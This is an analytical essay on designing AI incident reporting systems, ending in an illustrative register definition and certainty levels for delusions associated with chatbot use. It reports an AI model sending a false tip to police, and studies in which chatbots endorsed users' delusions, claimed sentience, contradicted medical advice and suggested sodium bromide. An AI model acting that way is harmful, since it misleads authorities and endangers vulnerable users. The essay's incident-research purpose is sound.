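Reporting deadlines that run from discovery can also miss slow detection. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but nearly all of it came before the company knew. A deadline that runs from discovery would have treated the notice as fairly prompt. Recording the dates of the event, its detection and the report would show whether a company was slow to detect an incident or to report it.

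## Writing a workable definition: proposals and a worked example

The OECD built a common framework for reporting AI incidents on its own broad definition, and intends it as a global benchmark for companies, regulators and archives. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a shared definition is appealing because definitions determine what a company must report and what it may be liable for, so conflicting ones cause friction that someone eventually has to resolve. Classification schemes can differ without causing this friction, because one can sort incidents by cause and another by type of harm.

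The main objection to a rule broad enough for every purpose is that it settles very little about a particular case. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The researchers cautioned that the notes were not evidence that chatbots had caused the harm. In February 2026 OECD AIM filed the whole study as a single incident because, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions". The broad definition let in a finding that AIID's editors would probably have filed as an issue, but OECD AIM recorded 38 possible cases as one certain case. The OECD's definition also covers diffuse and delayed harm, but it doesn't make anyone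 responsible for looking for it.

### A different rule for each purpose

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim start from the purpose of a reporting system. They set out seven choices that its designers have to make:

- whether the aim is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security
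- how close to harm an event must come
- whether the law compels reports
- who learns the reporter's name
- what the recipient does next

Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries and found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability. An engineer who fears a fine will not report a mistake to the agency that imposes it. A system for learning can therefore accept near misses and vague suspicions, while one that leads to penalties needs a threshold companies can check. McGregor similarly advises, "Be specific about your incident types", and expects many databases to share their data.

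Separate rules suit delayed harm well, since a research register can accept cases ten years after exposure while a regulator keeps its 15-day deadline. They help less with diffuse harm. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation staff, and one study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of airlines' collisions with wildlife reached the agency's systems. But people notice these collisions, and extra reporting channels don't help borrowers who haven't noticed that they were harmed.

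Totals from several systems also can't be added together, because one event may appear in three of them and another in none. Wei and Heim discuss a common reporting standard as a remedy, and in doing so they concede part of the case for a shared definition. However, the systems could collect the same fields and still differ on which events to count.

### Adding up small events

Gomez and colleagues grouped chatbot conversations by shared cause, and they propose doing the same as a general rule when judging how serious incidents are. The shared cause can be technical, a capability of the model, or part of the context of use, and each kind has its own time window. A single fake nude image will rarely pass a severity threshold, but a million counted together might.

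This works for aggregate harm made up of recorded events, but it can't add up events that nobody recorded, such as the extra death per thousand in the hospital with the triage tool. It also needs a severity scale that fits the harm. Both the chatbot and the deepfake cases in their test reached level 3 in several categories at once, and the framework had no way to combine those scores into a 4. Gomez and colleagues would also rate the same chatbot reply as more serious if the user already had psychosis, but current severity scales don't adjust for this.

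Access to data is the harder problem. Developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. The people who could assess the harm usually can't see what triggered it. If each company groups only its own incidents, a failure shared by five companies' chatbots may stay below the threshold at all five.

### Evidence against a company's own claims

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a company write a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. The case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of harms such as a major cyberattack. An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case, and the company must report it within 24 hours of discovery. For example, if the company had claimed that its model could not help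 a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then found a non-expert using it to do so, it would have to report this even if the attack caused no blackout.

Ortega argues that staff can check an event against a list of claims faster than they can decide whether it "could plausibly" lead to disaster, which is the test in the OECD's definition of a hazard. Nuclear regulators already work this way. In 2024 an American plant had to report that part of its containment had been out of action for eight hours, although no meltdown was expected.

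The proposal covers only extreme threats, but the idea could extend to diffuse harm. Suppose a company claims that an update will not cause delusions in more than one user in 100,000, and a randomised trial then suggests the rate is three in 100,000. That result would be an incident with a date but no named victim, which most current definitions don't allow for. For delayed harm, someone would have to keep testing the claim for years.

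Companies could reduce their incidents by claiming less, as Ortega concedes. A government body could review each document in advance and insist on certain broad claims. Even then, Ortega does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. A company with 200 precise claims would also report more incidents than one with five vague ones, so the totals would be useless for comparing companies.

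### Separate records for separate harms

The remaining option is to keep a different kind of record for each kind of harm. Parts of it appear in several proposals. For mental health, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, call for case registries, long-term studies of affected people, monitoring by developers, and a reporting channel like the UK's Yellow Card scheme for the side effects of medicines. A full set might look like this:

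| Record | What it counts | Where it helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event register | Cases with a victim and a date | Delayed harm, if the records last | People who never connect the harm with AI |
| Hazard log | Flaws and near misses | Harm that has not happened yet | Slow effects of a product that works as designed |
| Prevalence survey | People in a random sample, including non-users | Diffuse and aggregate harm | Rare harm |
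| Provider data | Conversations or decisions, by model version | Sudden changes after an update | What happened to the person afterwards |

A survey can't replace a register of people who sought help, because a survey of 10,000 users would find only about one case of a harm that affects one in 10,000. But the register can't show that a million other people have become slightly lonelier.

Critics could fairly object to the cost, and to the risk that each organisation leaves the hardest harm to somebody else. No company has to pay for a survey that includes people who don't use its product. The four sets of figures will also sometimes disagree, and a company or campaigner can quote whichever suits them. Even so, this proposal fits the evidence best, because no single record can detect all three kinds of harm. The other proposals can still improve its parts, for example by giving the records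 common fields or grouping events in the register.

### Levels of certainty

An event register needs a way to handle cases with poor evidence, which will be most AI cases. Vaccine safety has a good model. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of experts, writes definitions of illnesses that people report after vaccination. Each definition has tiers, but unlike with the measles tiers, weaker cases stay in the data with a lower grade.

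For Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, every level requires the same pattern of weakness and poor reflexes. *An Unusual Presentation of Acute Weakness* lists the differences: level 1 also requires supporting results from both spinal fluid and nerve tests, level 2 allows some of those results to be missing, and level 3 requires only the clinical signs. *Neonatal encephalopathy* defines the levels for that condition, a disturbance of brain function in newborns, by the number of signs. A baby with seizures or abnormal alertness is a level 3 case, and one who also has trouble breathing and poor muscle tone is a level 1 case.

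The levels are "entirely about diagnostic certainty, not the clinical severity of an event", according to *Neonatal seizures*. A baby who dies before anyone can run a test may be a level 3 case, while one who recovers within a day may be level 1. An analyst who wants few false cases can use level 1 alone, and one who wants to miss as few real cases as possible can use all three levels.

Two further levels cover reports that do not meet the criteria for any of these. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* describes how two physicians used them to sort German reports. Level 4 meant they lacked the information to decide, and level 5 meant they had ruled the syndrome out. Keeping the two separate prevents reports with missing medical records from being counted as reports of people who did not have the syndrome.

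None of these levels indicates whether the vaccine caused the illness. *Guillain-Barré syndrome following SARS-CoV-2 vaccination in the UK* based its reporting form on Brighton's recommendations for the illness and on a separate WHO procedure for judging causation. It set no limit on the time between vaccination and illness. Judging causation separately would help AI registers, because a reviewer can usually establish that a man had a delusion and used a chatbot long before anyone can show that one led to the other.

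### What psychiatrists know about chatbots and delusions

Delusions associated with chatbot use make a good test for a definition, because doctors have begun to publish cases but have not agreed on what counts as one. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, treats the related term "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot, not an established diagnosis.

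Au Yeung and colleagues weigh whether it should become a recognised condition. Recognition would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and would let researchers study the same thing. But existing diagnoses may already cover these patients, the popular name implies a cause that nobody has proved, and people already use it for mania or emotional dependence. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of the problem to agree on a working definition. A register can use such a definition before it is settled whether this is a new disease, just as CDC could track lead levels in people who were not ill.

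The most detailed case shows how several causes can overlap. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. Her doctors read the logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief. But she had also gone 36 hours without sleep, took a prescribed stimulant and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months after she recovered, she again slept little and the delusions returned, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports the case of a man whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but attributes the psychosis itself to a substance.

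Larger studies of medical records have found few cases. The Danish researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and 11 of their 38 patients had delusions. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and sorted them into three groups:

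| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI featured in a delusion, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Harmless use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients in the first group were 0.013% of everyone who received care. That is probably too low, because it counts only patients who mentioned a chatbot and whose doctor wrote it down. Comparing it with OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania means little, although Bergson and colleagues say the two figures converge. Theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week, whatever the cause of their symptoms.

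A first episode also doesn't mean that the patient was previously healthy. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that chatbot use had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Reports sent to a support group describe more severe harm. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found clear signs of delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. Four reports described a suicide. The reports show what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people had come forward specifically to report harm.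 The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients at his Boston hospital but never saw one.

Chat logs can fill some gaps in medical records. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots frequently affirmed deluded users and claimed to be sentient. But identifying a delusion from text is difficult. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) defined a delusional message as one that seriously endorses something impossible or highly implausible. The paper's automated classifier found 80% of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional, but a third of the messages it flagged were false positives. The raters agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.53).

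### An illustrative definition

The definition below is an invented example, not a proposal for diagnosis. It is meant for an event register in which each episode is a case, so a relapse after full recovery counts as a new case.

| Part | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | The person holds an impossible or highly implausible belief for at least a day, despite clear evidence against it |
| Exposure | The person discussed the subject of the belief with an AI chatbot |
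| Time window | At least one such conversation took place in the 30 days before the belief began or clearly worsened |
| Exclusions | Fiction, role play and jokes; beliefs normal in the person's culture; a belief that AI is conscious, with nothing more |
| Record, but do not exclude | Drugs, lack of sleep, earlier mental illness, and whether the chatbot agreed |

Reviewers then grade the evidence:

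| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | A clinician has assessed the delusion, and dated chat logs show the conversations |
| 2 | One of the two, with the person or a relative supplying the rest |
| 3 | A detailed account from the person or a relative, with neither |
| 4 | Too little information to decide |
| 5 | Enough information to show that the case fails a criterion |

Without the exclusion for beliefs that AI is conscious, a register could count tens of millions of American adults as cases. Morrin and colleagues found such beliefs in 47 of the 102 delusional reports they analysed, but Au Yeung and colleagues cite a poll in which 10% to 20% of American adults held the same view.

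The definition does not exclude cases involving drugs or lack of sleep, because doing so could remove the woman whose doctors read her logs. The WHO's definition of long COVID has this kind of exclusion, requiring that no other diagnosis explain the symptoms. The woman's first episode is a level 1 case. Her second is uncertain because it counts only if she discussed her brother, or another subject of her delusions, with the chatbot in the month before.

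The definition includes cases whether or not the chatbot agreed with the belief, so that researchers can use the register to find out whether people whose chatbots agreed with them fared worse than people whose chatbots objected. The exposure criterion does, however, require a conversation about the delusion. Pierre and colleagues mention someone who developed psychosis after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. That person was harmed by advice about a chemical, so the case belongs in the register as a poisoning.

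The 30-day window is the least certain part of the definition. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks. Counting from the latest conversation includes people who have used a chatbot for years, but excludes anyone who falls ill long after stopping. Only a study that follows former users could show whether such people exist.

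### Four invented cases

A student spends her nights for three weeks asking a chatbot about hidden messages in songs, and becomes certain that a dead singer is speaking to her. A psychiatrist diagnoses a delusion and reads the chat logs. The student takes a prescribed stimulant and has hardly slept.

An engineer tells his wife that he and a chatbot have worked out how to switch off gravity. He leaves his job, talks to the chatbot every day and dismisses his colleagues' objections for two months. He refuses to see a doctor and has deleted the conversations. His wife sends in a report.

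A man with schizophrenia, stable for years, tells his nurse that ChatGPT is broadcasting his thoughts. He has never used a chatbot.

A woman discusses her suspicions about her neighbours with a companion chatbot until January, when she cancels her subscription but keeps the chat logs. In June she becomes certain that her neighbours are poisoning her water, and a psychiatrist diagnoses a delusion.

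| Rule | Student | Engineer | Man with schizophrenia | Woman with neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Level 1 | Level 3 | No | No | 2 |
| AI in the delusion is enough, without any use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Window of 12 months | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Any other likely cause rules a case out | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

Loosening the exposure rule gives the same total as loosening the time window but counts different people. If Bergson and colleagues had loosened the exposure rule in their Vanderbilt study to include patients whose delusions merely featured AI, their total would have doubled from 28 to 56, and the share in a first psychotic episode would have fallen from 61% to 45%. A psychiatrist who didn't know the definition had changed might conclude that the problem was spreading to people with longer illnesses.

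None of the versions counts a user whom a chatbot has made slightly more suspicious of other people. If there are millions of such users, researchers would need a survey or a randomised trial to find them.

### Keeping the count comparable

Every record should include the version number of the definition the reviewer used and the facts behind the decision. An analyst can later apply a 12-month window to the woman's case if the register keeps the date of her last conversation, but not if it keeps only the word "excluded". The reviewers' instructions need version numbers too, since doctors in China halved the count of hepatitis B by applying unchanged criteria more strictly.

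Before launch, the register's staff should test the definition on a few hundred examples that clinicians have already reviewed, including clear non-cases such as the patients who looked up recipes. Two people should grade each example separately. When Morrin and colleagues did this, their clinicians disagreed about delusions in 29% of reports (kappa 0.52), though some disagreements were only over whether a delusion was "present" or "possibly mentioned". Agreement was worse on whether the person had become mentally ill for the first time (kappa 0.35), which is a good reason to leave that judgment out of the criteria.

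A pilot can also show that the form is inadequate. Only 86 of the 185 reports gave even the month in which the harm began, so reviewers applying a 30-day window would have to put most reports in level 4. The question on the relatives' form was "When did this happen?" A better form would have separate questions about when the belief began and when the person had last discussed it with a chatbot. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* could help doctors collect these details, because it gives them a structure for asking how and why a patient uses AI.

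The pilot should include places with poor records. For this reason, Sintayehu, Shaum and colleagues (2024), in *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings*, tested several of Brighton's definitions in Addis Ababa hospitals. A one-page checklist that defines each term would serve reviewers better than a definition written like a journal article. *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines* criticises Brighton's definitions for reading that way, which makes it hard for doctors to check symptoms against them and for programmers to automate them.

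Brighton plans to review its definitions every three to five years. A definition for chatbot harms will probably need a review every year because the products change quickly, but the editors should hold small changes until then. At each revision, reviewers should apply the old and new versions to the same reports for several months. They should publish the bridging ratio for each level of certainty, because a new rule about chat logs, for instance, could move many cases between levels 1 and 2 without changing the total.

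The register should also publish how many reports failed each criterion. For the four invented cases, that would be one with no chatbot use and one outside the time window. Anyone who disagreed with either rule could then work out a different total. Readers can recalculate the Vanderbilt figure as 56 only because Bergson and colleagues reported the patients they left out.
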